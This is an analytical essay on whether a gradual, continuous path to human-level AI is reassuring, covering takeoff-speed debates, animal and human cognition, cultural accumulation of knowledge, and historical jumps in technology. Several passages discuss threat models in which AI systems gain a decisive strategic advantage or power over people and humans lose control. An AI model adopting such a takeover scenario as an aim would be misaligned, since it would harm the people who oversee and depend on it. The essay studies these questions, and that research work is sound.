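# Whether continuity between current and human-level AI is a reason for reassurance

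## The argument that a gradual path to human-level AI is reassuring

Researchers and philosophers have disputed since the 1960s how artificial intelligence (AI) will reach human-level ability and what will happen after that. Some expect an abrupt break, in which a machine reaches a certain level, starts to improve itself and soon far surpasses people. Others expect machines to keep overtaking people at one task after another while companies, governments and the public adjust. Many who hold this gradual view find it reassuring. They reason that if today's systems differ from human-level ones only in degree, the change will come slowly, and its dangers will be larger or smaller versions of dangers that societies already handle.

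The argument has one premise and two inferences:

1. Intelligence is continuous: it varies by degree, and no qualitative gap separates current AI from human-level AI.
2. So the passage from human-level AI to something far more capable will be slow.
3. So advanced AI will bring no new kind of risk.

Line 1 is the continuity thesis. Few of the argument's best-known proponents defend all three lines without qualification, and the more careful ones do not assert the third. Separating the lines is still useful because a person can accept one and reject the next, and because people often mistake evidence for the continuity thesis for evidence for the whole argument.

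Human-level AI can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work as well as people can. Many authors use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean much the same thing. Superintelligence greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, and takeoff speed refers to how long this transition takes.

"Slow takeoff" has two meanings. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined it as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, whereas at the roughly 3% of recent decades it takes about 23 years. Christiano expects a slow takeoff in his sense because he thinks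 weaker AI systems will already have transformed the economy when stronger ones arrive, but growth would still be several times faster than anyone alive is used to. People who hear that experts expect a slow takeoff and picture Bostrom's decades are reassured only because they have confused the two meanings.

### Three things called continuity

The word "continuous" causes a similar problem. The continuity in line 1 is continuity of kind, which is about what minds are and implies nothing about the rate of change. Rats, chimpanzees and humans could all lie on one scale even if evolution covered the last stretch of it quickly.

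Continuity per unit of input means that AI capability develops without large jumps as computation and research effort increase. Google DeepMind assumes this kind of continuity in its safety planning. The opposite is a discontinuity, a jump well above the earlier trend, which researchers often measure by the number of years that much progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

Continuity over calendar time means that capability rises without large jumps from month to month. This is the sense that matters to a regulator or a safety team, and it needs an extra condition, namely that the inputs do not surge. Write C for capability and E for the inputs. Then

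dC/dt = (dC/dE) × (dE/dt).

A smooth relation between capability and inputs limits how much capability rises per unit of input (dC/dE), but not how fast inputs grow (dE/dt). Suppose, for illustration, that capability rises one step for every tenfold increase in inputs. If inputs grow fourfold a year, a step takes about twenty months. If AI systems then take over the research and effective inputs grow tenfold a month, a step takes one month, even though a plot of capability against inputs would show no kink.

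The inference in line 2 from continuity of kind to a slow takeoff therefore also requires continuity per unit of input and some reason to think that the inputs will grow at a modest pace.

### What the gradual view is an answer to

Much of gradualism's appeal comes from its contrast with the idea of an intelligence explosion, a term the British mathematician I. J. Good used in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided that the machine was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Later writers call the cycle of AI systems developing more capable AI systems recursive self-improvement.

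Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the intelligence explosion central to the case for AI risk in the 2000s. He defended a version in which one project's system gains a large lead over the rest of the world in weeks or even hours. Bostrom was more cautious about timing. He modelled the rate of improvement as the effort applied to the problem divided by the problem's resistance to it, and argued that effort would rise steeply once the system contributed to its own design. He considered a takeoff lasting years or less more likely than one lasting decades. He thought a fast enough takeoff might give one project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition.

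Many readers took all this to mean that AI would make an abrupt jump in ability, and gradualism is a natural reply to that idea. It answers the underlying arguments less well. David Chalmers, who gave the most careful philosophical statement of the intelligence explosion argument in 2010, reasoned from human-level AI to somewhat better AI, and from there to vastly better AI. His premise was that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He stipulated only that each of the two steps beyond human level would come "within decades", though he thought "within years" a reasonable guess. His argument assumes smooth improvement and doesn't require a gap in kind, so a person could accept all of line 1 and still accept his argument.

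The better academic criticism therefore doesn't depend on whether minds differ by degree. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) takes Chalmers and Bostrom as the leading philosophical defenders of the view that self-improving agents will soon exceed ordinary people by orders of magnitude. He disputes line 2 by arguing that their growth assumptions lack support.

### The case its proponents make

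The fullest defence of gradualism comes from the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020). In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, he grants that humans differ in kind from chimpanzees because they have symbolic language and build on their ancestors' inventions. He calls these "zero-to-one" differences and holds that nobody can repeat them. For example, a species can go from no physics to physics only once, but it can keep improving its physics after that. On this view, the gap between superintelligence and humans would not be like the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Vinding adds that the leap took place mostly between early and modern humans, through culture, over thousands of years and with roughly the same brains. If so, we should not expect a better "brain" in a single machine to reproduce it.

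The list of zero-to-one steps may be incomplete, because people might be unable to name an ability they lack, just as a chimpanzee could not have named language. Vinding, drawing on the economist Robin Hanson and the technologist Ramez Naam, replies that abstract understanding is already general, so people can describe even a galaxy-sized mind using physics, economics and game theory. This is persuasive about comprehension but less so about competence, since a person can fully understand the principles of chess and still lose every game to a computer.

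Vinding also uses chess as evidence that the human range is wide. A beginner has an Elo rating of around 300, the highest human rating is 2882, and he cites estimates of about 3600 for the best possible play. Computers took more than four decades to get from beating novices to beating the world champion. By these figures, the gap between novice and champion is much larger than the gap between champion and perfect play. This is the reverse of the popular picture, in which the village idiot and Einstein are close together and machines quickly pass both. Vinding grants that chess is one limited game. This matters because strong players tend to draw, so a ceiling on ratings partly reflects the game itself, and scientific research has no obvious counterpart to the draw.

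The main argument for a slow takeoff is that bottlenecks would limit the pace of progress. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding notes that machines have long helped to build better machines, and that the result has been steady growth. His example, from Naam, is Intel, which designs each generation of processors on computers that run on the previous one. If a million times as many agents were writing better software, Vinding argues, hardware production and energy would soon become the constraints, so whether intelligence could explode would depend on whether the economy could. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to an essay by Lukas Gloor, he also points to physical limits. Most engines and energy-harvesting machines already run at 15 to 40 percent of their maximum possible efficiency, which could double only a couple of times at most.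 He thinks much of the talk about explosions confuses two meanings of intelligence, cognitive ability and the general ability to achieve goals, and that the latter depends on power plants and supply chains as much as on thought.

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for his work on measuring general intelligence, made a related case in a 2017 essay on the implausibility of an intelligence explosion. He argued that science already improves itself recursively, because its results become tools for further research. Yet it uses exponentially more people and money while its output, by his estimate, grows only linearly. He expects self-improving AI to meet the same friction and to progress linearly too.

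This is probably the strongest part of the reassuring case, and it hardly depends on line 1. Scarce chips and slow mining would delay a takeoff, and abundant chips and fast mining would speed it up, whether or not a deep gulf separates human minds from all others. Vinding also concedes that the growth rate of the world economy has risen sharply in the past, but he thinks recent trends give reason to doubt that it will do so again. In his reply to Gloor, he forecasts that machines will pass people task by task in the "usual, gradual way". The order in which machines have gained abilities supports this forecast better than his examples do. He listed meaningful conversation among the things computers could not do, and language models can now do it.

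Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is reassured for different reasons. His 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* opens with the claim that takeoff has already started and has so far felt less strange than one would have guessed. He writes that an exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it, and that people come to treat wonders as routine and then ask for more. But he expects fast progress, forecasting large gains within a few years and describing the use of AI in AI research as an early form of recursive self-improvement. He takes comfort from the smoothness of progress and from human adaptability, so his argument skips line 2. He also lists getting AI systems to act on what people really want as work still to be done.

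The best support for line 3, the remaining line, is that weaker systems will fail first, and less badly. In a 2019 interview, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that AI systems will probably fail in ways short of extinction before they fail in ways that cause it, and that people will learn from the early failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), two critics of such views, discuss the interview in their survey *AI Risk Skepticism*. If Shah is right, a precursor system, which shows the faults of a later and stronger system in milder form, would serve as a rehearsal. Shah gave a 90% chance that things go well by default. He also held that a takeoff is slow if it is gradual, however many years it takes, so his hopes rest on continuity per unit of input. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that even a soft takeoff might last only ten or twenty years, which is little time for institutions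 to change. The objection is fair, but it concerns how much time there is and doesn't address whether the early failures would resemble the later ones, which line 3 depends on.

Vinding thinks a sudden takeoff inside one system is unlikely, and concludes that people overrate that scenario and neglect cultural and institutional ones. He does not claim that a gradual path is reassuring, and adds that his points are "by no means a case for complacency about risks from AI".

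### How often people reason this way

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) analysed 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to April 2025. The long-form interview programme has hosted many prominent figures in AI. Two language models independently summarised what each guest said about AI and broke it into a conclusion and the premises behind it, and a third compared and merged the two versions. The models labelled every premise by type (a present fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value judgment) and added any unstated premises that a guest's reasoning needed. Truong and colleagues then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for the earliest point at which the reasoning behind each pair diverged.

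In an enlarged version of the analysis, with 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, Truong and colleagues catalogue the causal stories that guests told. The most common optimistic story about the speed of AI progress, told by ten guests, was that progress is narrow and gradual and no path to sudden human-level AI is in sight, so catastrophe is neither imminent nor credible. Two guests argued that step-by-step development lets engineers add controls at each stage. Two said that computing infrastructure takes years to build, which gives society time to observe and respond. One argued from friction and bottlenecks. The same person may appear under several headings, so adding these figures together could count some people more than once.

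Ten people told this story, but it only partly matches the argument in lines 1 to 3. It includes the claim that general intelligence may require major breakthroughs beyond current deep learning, which comes close to denying the continuity thesis. Two people made the pure form of the argument, that gradual development itself makes AI safe.

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, stated that AGI will arrive through incremental progress, that society will improve its guardrails along the way, and that jet engines became safe through decades of small improvements. He left unstated the two premises that connect the pace of progress to safety, which are that gradual development allows time for safety measures and that AI safety will follow the pattern of other complex technologies. The models that reconstructed his reasoning supplied both, and the argument is weak at this point. Nearly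 96% of all the reasoning chains in the original analysis had a gap of this kind, so LeCun's is no worse than the rest.

The evidence is limited because podcast guests are not a sample of experts, about 88% of them were men, and language models did the reading. The counts are good enough to show that the reasoning circulates among influential people, but not much more.

### The same comfort from the opposite premise

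Some people are reassured about AI because they think intelligence is *not* continuous. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research from the 1960s onwards, accused the field of a first-step fallacy, in which researchers treat an early success as a step towards human-level intelligence when it may not lead there. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar criticism in her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. The first of the four fallacies it describes is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. If Dreyfus and Mitchell are right, impressive systems are weak evidence that superintelligence is near, and people can worry about it later or not at all. At a public debate in Toronto in 2023,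 Mitchell and LeCun both argued against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat.

Continuity can equally be a reason for alarm. Gloor, in the essay that Vinding answers, denies that there is any threshold of "absolute intelligence" and describes a gradient with rats at 100, chimpanzees at 350, average humans at 500 and Einstein at 750. Because the scale has no upper limit, he concludes that nothing will stop machines at the human level, and he urges altruists to make AI their priority. Three of the podcast guests also argued from continuity to a pessimistic conclusion. They said that the damage a system does when it fails grows with its capability, so a system with power over a whole civilisation can do damage on that scale.

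One can also reject the single scale of intelligence on which both camps rely. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. There would then be no particular moment at which AI became "human-level". A gradualist can welcome that, since it leaves no obvious point for an intelligence explosion to begin. A pessimist can answer that two or three abilities might make a system dangerous while it still fails at tasks a child can do.

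Belief or disbelief in line 1 therefore predicts rather little about whether a person is worried. People disagree over later steps in the argument, and the podcast study supports this. Among 1,072 pairs of opposed arguments about extinction in the original analysis, Truong and colleagues traced about 37% to a first disagreement about causes and 27% to one about forecasts, compared with 19% about present or past facts and 1% about values.

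### What evidence could settle each step

The evidence on the continuity thesis comes from comparative psychology, which studies whether human minds differ from animal minds in degree or in kind, and from the history of technology, which shows how often sudden jumps occur. Experiments that train increasingly large models test the claim that capability rises smoothly as inputs increase.

None of this determines how quickly AI will advance. Whether takeoff will be slow depends on how fast the inputs to AI research grow once AI systems do part of the work, and on how soon chips, energy or experiments run short. Economic growth models describe the conditions under which this feedback loop speeds up or dies away, and measurements of AI progress show whether it has sped up or slowed so far.

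Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Predicting Long-Term Technological Change*, are sceptical that facts about AI will resolve such disputes. They regard the main debates about AI's future as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, more than as disagreements about the technology. This seems partly right, since two people can look at the same smooth curve and one will compare it to the development of jet engines, the other to that of nuclear weapons. But growth rates can be measured whatever one's reading of history, and several of the forecasts at issue give dates, so they can be checked.

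The inference that gradual progress will bring familiar risks is the hardest to test. Researchers can use conceptual argument to show whether a series of small changes could add up to an unprecedented danger, and they can use the record of incidents and safety tests to show whether weak systems have given adequate warning of what stronger ones do. Truong and colleagues judge that research can narrow the range of plausible answers about whether people can keep control of advanced AI, without fully settling the question.

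## What comparisons of animal, human and machine minds show

Charles Darwin argued for continuity between animal and human minds in *The Descent of Man* (1871), where he judged the difference between humans and the most advanced animals to be "certainly one of degree and not of kind". He still called the difference immense, and he imagined an ape admitting that it could not solve a mathematical problem or reflect on God. In a passage that the psychologist Derek Penn (2011) quotes in his slides *why are we so odd*, Darwin added that the difference would remain immense even if people had improved an ape as much as they have improved the dog from the wolf. His claim was about where human minds came from, and it doesn't imply that a difference of degree has modest consequences.

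### Experiments on animal reasoning

Penn also co-wrote the best-known modern case against Darwin's sentence. *Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) argues that human and animal minds work differently despite their biological continuity. Animals are good at recognizing relations they can perceive, such as whether two pictures look alike. On this view, only people reason about relations between relations, regardless of what the things involved look like. A preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, even though nests and doghouses look little alike.

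Penn and colleagues look for the simplest process that could explain well-known successes by animals. In the same-different task, an animal sees two items and responds one way if they match and another if they don't. In relational matching, it sees a pair such as AA and must pick BB over CD, or sees EF and must pick GH over JJ. Parrots, dolphins, baboons and pigeons have all passed the same-different task, and several apes have passed relational matching. But an animal could pass both by sensing how varied a display is, without any concept of sameness.

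In information theory, entropy measures variety. It is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the display that icon i takes up. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0 and sixteen different ones an entropy of 4 bits. With only two icons, the values are 0 and 1, which are harder to tell apart. An animal that relies on variety should therefore get worse at recognising "different" when the display shrinks, but stay as good at recognising "same". When Fagot and colleagues (2001) cut the sample from sixteen icons to two, their baboons fell to chance on "different" trials but kept their score on "same" trials, while the two people they tested were barely affected. The study used only two baboons, but pigeons and baboons in other experiments also found sixteen items much easier than two.

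The trap-tube task tests whether animals understand causes. A piece of food lies in a transparent tube with a hole in the middle, and the animal has to push the food out with a stick without letting it drop through the hole. One of four capuchin monkeys learned the task, after about 90 trials. When the experimenters turned the tube over so that the hole faced upwards and could no longer trap anything, the monkey kept avoiding it. Three of seven chimpanzees learned the task as adults, and none of the seven treated the harmless hole differently from the working trap. Three-year-old children solve the task within a few trials.

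Penn and colleagues read the evidence on social reasoning in the same way. Scrub-jays that hide food in front of a rival tend to move it later, as if they knew what the rival knew, but a simple rule of moving any food that a competitor has looked towards would produce the same behaviour. Fish that have watched their neighbours fight prefer to stay near the weaker of two rivals, even when they never saw those two fight each other. The fish are making a real inference, but about their own prospects, and nobody has shown that a fish could work out how two other fish would fare against each other. After reviewing many such cases, Penn and colleagues conclude that there is good evidence that animals lack this kind of reasoning, not merely a lack of evidence that they have it.

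The journal printed Penn and colleagues' paper together with replies from other researchers. MindBlog's *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds* (2008) describes the replies as mainly hostile, with several pointing to flexible reasoning in dolphins and birds. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, noted that nobody yet knows which early experiences lead children to relational thought, and that animals given those experiences might do better. Lupyan, in *Taking symbols for granted*, asked whether the gap comes from external symbol systems. Another commentator suggested that people can solve a logic puzzle by picturing a Venn diagram only because someone first drew one on paper. Penn and colleagues had a partial answer. Decades of training with symbols have not given any animal a real grammar, whereas a man who had lost the ability to produce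 or understand sentences still passed tests of causal and social reasoning. That suggests the brain has to be ready for language before language can do much for it, although the man had been fluent for most of his life.

In a reply more directly relevant to AI, *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) attributes the apparent gap between human and animal minds to the extinction of every closely related hominid. Chimpanzees are our nearest surviving relatives, so the intermediate cases are missing whether human cognition evolved gradually or in a jump. The gap between surviving species is therefore poor evidence of a jump.

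Penn and colleagues accept that evolution contains no unbridgeable gaps. They describe the discontinuity between human and animal minds as a difference in how closely they approximate a physical symbol system, which manipulates structured symbols by rules. Gordon Burghardt, one of the commentators, complained that "kind" has at least three meanings, and that Penn and colleagues would almost certainly reject the only one that contradicts Darwin. Bruce Bridgeman thought both sides were right, because small changes in how a brain is organised can have enormous effects. He suggested that a mechanism for planning actions, which other primates also have, came to organise speech as well, so that people could take in their own conclusions and think about them again. Bridgeman's reading of the dispute seems the most sensible. The gap in performance is large and researchers disagree about its cause,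 but it could still have arisen gradually.

Machines have since made relational reasoning look less like a barrier. In 2023, Keith Holyoak, one of the three authors, reported with Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu that GPT-3, an early large language model, matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy problem. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then found that the models of the time did much worse than people when the problems used an unfamiliar alphabet. The ability was brittle, but it appeared in a system that nobody had designed to reason by analogy.

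### What neuron counts can show

Anatomy supports Darwin on one point. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel concluded from cell counts that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. She dissolves brain tissue into a uniform suspension and counts the cell nuclei in samples of it. In 2009, she and her colleagues estimated that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. The total is close to what one would expect of a primate brain of this size, and about three times her estimate for a chimpanzee. A rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh around 35 kilograms, because rodent neurons get bigger as they become more numerous.

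Human intelligence did not require an exceptional number of neurons for the size of the human brain. Neuron counts also don't show that more neurons produce more ability. An African elephant has about 257 billion, three times as many as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum. Humans have far more neurons than elephants in the cortex, but by one estimate the long-finned pilot whale has more than twice as many cortical neurons as a person. Counts also leave out how neurons connect and what the animal has learned. People with brains of modern size lived as foragers for most of the history of the species, so the growth in human power since then did not come from extra neurons.

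### The argument from apes

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about six or seven million years ago, and their brains follow the same basic plan. Yet whether chimpanzees survive in the wild now depends on how people use land, enforce hunting laws and fund conservation. If human minds differ from those of other apes only in degree, that difference was still enough to give humans control over the other apes' fate.

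This counterexample shows that two minds can be alike in kind and vastly unequal in power, so the continuity thesis cannot by itself establish that advanced AI will be safe. The view of Penn and colleagues isn't reassuring either, because it holds that gradual biological change led to a human mind that works differently from other animals' minds.

Some people also use the evolution of humans from ape-like ancestors to forecast AI progress. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes the reasoning: ancestors no more capable than chimpanzees evolved, in a geologically short time, into a species with language, art and science, so AI may make a similar leap. This forecast requires a much stronger assumption than the counterexample does, because it takes a single episode in evolution as a guide to how engineered products will improve.

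Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, disputes the forecast. He argues that evolution can improve smoothly on the narrow measure it selects for while other traits change very fast. In his view, chimpanzees are nearly useless for technology because evolution did not select them for usefulness. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expects AI's usefulness to grow more steadily.

He also uses Bayes' theorem to limit how much the human leap can count as evidence that intelligence is peculiar. Let p be the probability that his story about selection is correct, supposing that intelligence is an ordinary technology. If the story predicts the leap, then the leap had a probability of at least p even if intelligence is ordinary, so observing it can multiply the odds that intelligence is peculiar by at most 1/p. Someone who gives the story an even chance should at most double those odds, while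 someone who gives it one chance in twenty could multiply them by as much as twenty. The dispute is therefore about how plausible the story is, which the formula can't settle.

Yudkowsky finds it implausible. In a discussion of the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he replied that evolution never selected people for nuclear engineering either, yet brains selected for chipping hand axes and outwitting each other turned out to be able to build reactors. He argued that because natural selection works by adding relatively few genes, there must be small changes to a chimpanzee-like design that open up many fields at once, and AI developers could come across one too. He granted that gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small adjustments, picks up shallow patterns across a wide range of tasks. To that extent, he expects AI to follow Christiano's path more closely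 than evolution did.

The disagreement depends on whether simple and powerful improvements can stay hidden while many people are looking for them. In the comments on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, one reader grants that such changes to chimpanzees must have existed, since humans evolved, but asks why researchers would miss the equivalent changes in AI. Researchers should find easy improvements early, while AI systems are still too weak for those improvements to transform anything. This argument favours Christiano's view, though less so if some improvements are useless until other parts are in place. Researchers might try such an improvement, drop it, and see its value only years later.

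Even if Christiano is right, there is little reason for reassurance. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay that criticises his reply, points out that the continuous takeoff he expects is much faster than any mainstream view predicts. His reply also concerns how AI progresses and does not answer the counterexample, since steady progress could still end in a gap as wide as the one between people and chimpanzees.

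### Power from accumulated knowledge

On the cultural account, humans may not owe their power to individual intelligence. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the fullest case for this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). European explorers stranded in unfamiliar country often starved where local foragers lived well, though they were no less intelligent. They lacked techniques for finding and preparing food that had built up over generations and that no single person could have worked out in time. Henrich also cites experiments in which toddlers did about as well as chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from a demonstration.

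The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, applies this idea to AI by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from other people's discoveries and from the institutions that let strangers cooperate. A machine as intelligent as one person should therefore achieve about as much on its own as Alice does. Even a machine twice as intelligent as anyone alive would not get technology twice as good, she argues, because each individual adds almost nothing to what humanity has already built up. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. Grace adds that elephants are much more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them.

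*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* attributes the speed of humanity's rise to causes peculiar to evolution. If that is right, the human leap may be hard to repeat. Culture is a good candidate. For most of evolutionary history, what an animal learned in its lifetime died with it, except for the little that others picked up by imitation. Once people began to pass on most of what they learned, knowledge could grow thousands of times faster than genes change. AI systems start with that knowledge, so they cannot gain it a second time. Vinding's "zero-to-one" argument rests on much the same idea.

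But AI systems would probably inherit the advantage, and they might use it better. Much of what people know is in writing, and language models learn from enormous quantities of text. Grace's best guess is that AI will easily beat people at extracting information from humanity's stockpile of knowledge and at coordinating. A person needs about two decades to absorb a modest share of what others know, whereas a company can copy a trained model in far less time, and each copy has everything the original learned. Henrich argues that larger and better-connected groups invent more and forget less, and a population of AI systems could be very large and very well connected.

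Some of the inheritance is harder to transfer. People pick up customs and practical skills by living among others, and a factory embodies knowledge that its owner may be unable to explain, let alone put online. Copies of a model also don't share what each one learns in use unless developers retrain the model or give the copies a common memory. Grace's more important reservation is that a person's power depends on being employed, listened to, paid and protected by law. People can withhold these things from AI systems, and the systems' owners may keep what the systems earn. But people can also decide to loosen these limits, and firms would have a commercial motive to do so.

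The cultural account is therefore reassuring about one machine slightly more intelligent than a person, which would be in Alice's position, or in Bob's if it had access to society. It is much less reassuring about a hundred thousand such machines working together, and Grace accepts that a large enough group could make great progress. She concludes that AI systems are probably at least as likely to outperform humans under her account as under the usual story about individual intelligence.

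### If there is no single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejects the assumption made so far that minds form a ladder, with apes below people and superintelligence above. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium, he points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because each combines many kinds of cognition in different amounts. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and that AI will be a collection of alien minds, each better than people at some things and worse at others.

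We can score each mind on a list of abilities and combine the scores into a total by giving each ability a weight. If a squirrel scores higher than a person on one ability and lower on another, either can have the higher total, depending on the weights. But if one mind scores higher than another on every ability, its total is higher whatever positive weights we choose. "Smarter than humans" would then have a clear meaning, which is roughly what Bostrom means by superintelligence.

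To rule that case out, Kelly also claims that engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so a general-purpose mind will always lose to specialists. He compares AI to industrial machines, which as a class beat people at every physical feat, although no single machine does. The comparison is weaker for software, because trade-offs are most severe when resources are fixed, and developers can enlarge a system or let it call on specialised programs. The fact that no single machine beats people at everything would also be little comfort if one organisation, or one controlling program, could use all the machines together.

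Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in a range of environments. They argue that goals and environments are so numerous, and so hard to classify, that any formula for combining them into one score has an equally plausible rival that gives a very different answer. Graphs of an intelligence explosion show such a score rising exponentially, so the criticism applies to them too. Drawing on the philosopher Susan Schneider, they also reject the view that AI progresses from narrow systems to human-like ones and then to superintelligence.

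Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main evidence is the way machines fail. Researchers can make an image classifier miscategorize a photograph by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the classifiers understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the classifiers respond consistently to real patterns that people cannot see. They compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack intelligence. So neither an absurd mistake nor a high IQ test score is good evidence of a system's general ability.

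The first half of that conclusion undermines a common reason for calm. If minds could be ranked on a single ladder, a system that makes mistakes no child would make would rank below a child, and people could expect to see it improve gradually before it became dangerous. With uneven abilities, people can't count on that warning, because expert skill at writing malicious software or designing pathogens could arrive before those mistakes stop. Unevenness doesn't in itself protect people either, because a system could have power over them while being worse than they are at some tasks. People, for example, decide which woods to cut down even though they are much worse than squirrels at remembering where acorns are buried.

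The argument for alarm based on the ladder also becomes weaker. It usually says that AI will be to people as people are to chimpanzees, which assumes that a lead in the abilities researchers measure will extend to every other ability. A system could surpass all mathematicians and still be poor at judging whom to trust or at running an organisation through a crisis. Anyone who uses the ape comparison to predict that people will lose control would have to show that AI will lead in the abilities that gave humans power over other species. On the cultural account, those are mainly learning from others and acting together in large numbers.

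## How often past technologies advanced in jumps

Evolution produced human intelligence only once, and one case can't show how often sudden advances happen. The history of engineering offers many more cases, and AI is a product of engineering. If other technologies had often jumped decades ahead of their earlier trends, a smooth path to human-level AI would be unlikely.

Grace and three colleagues looked for such leaps in the history of ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies. They published the results in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). AI Impacts is a research group that studies the likely course and effects of AI. Google DeepMind has since used the survey's base rate in its safety planning.

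### How the survey counted jumps

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers started with about ninety suggestions of possible jumps rather than a random sample of technologies. They gathered these by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They then looked for measures of progress with usable historical data, and ended up with 38 trends from 21 case studies.

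The researchers measured each jump by calculating how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same progress, then subtracting the time that had actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so gaining them in five years is a 95-year jump. The researchers counted jumps of at least ten years as substantial and those of at least a hundred as large. They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

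When a measure grows by a steady percentage, the calculation uses doublings:

jump = doubling time × log₂(new value ÷ old value) − years elapsed.

Nuclear weapons show how this works. The measure is an explosive's power compared with the same weight of TNT.

1. Gunpowder, around the year 800, scored about 0.5, and the best explosive of 1942 scored 1.85. That is 1.89 doublings in 1,142 years, or one every 605 years.
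2. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, scored about 4,500. That is some 2,430 times the 1942 figure, or 11.25 doublings.
3. At 605 years each, 11.25 doublings would have taken about 6,800 years. They took three, so the jump is still about 6,800 years.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rounds this to seven thousand years. The exact number means little because it is based on sparse data covering a thousand years, but the jump is still more than three thousand years if gunpowder is left out or the trend is assumed to be linear.

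### What the survey found

AI Impacts found a substantial jump in 20 of the 38 trends and a large one in 15. In all, 63 events produced 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. Only ten of these events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was one of the ten. It put the record for crossing the ocean about 350 years ahead of the trend, although aircraft had not suddenly become fast. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner of 1909. With enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Aircraft got steadily faster over the next sixteen years, but they didn't appear in the record because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles. Once one could,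 all that progress counted at once. Intercontinental missiles produced a jump of around 500 years in much the same way, and Grace thinks someone watching the trends in rocketry could have predicted it.

The size of a jump can depend heavily on which trend a researcher compares it with. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ships normally grow at a steady percentage, it was around 400 years ahead of the trend. But Royal Navy ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and compared with an extension of that curve, it was 11 or 13 years ahead.

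### What the base rate can bear

About a third of the trends AI Impacts surveyed (12 of 38) contained a large, robust jump. This overstates how common such jumps are in technology generally, because the researchers went looking for them. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound. People also seem to overestimate how often past breakthroughs were big jumps. In a comment on *a prior for technological discontinuities*, which estimates a base rate from a separate list of technologies, one of the survey's contributors compared that list with the survey. Eight technologies appeared in both. The list's author had judged seven of them to be plausible cases of a big jump, and the survey's measurements confirmed three.

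The share of trends that ever jumped also doesn't give the chance of a jump in a particular period, such as the years just before human-level AI. That requires a rate per year. The survey's average was about one large, robust jump per trend per thousand years, or a 1% chance in a given decade. This is probably too low for modern technology, since the average includes millennia in which few people were trying to improve anything. Nine of the ten events took place between the 1850s and the 1980s. Even at several times the average rate, a large jump in a given trend would be unlikely in any one decade.

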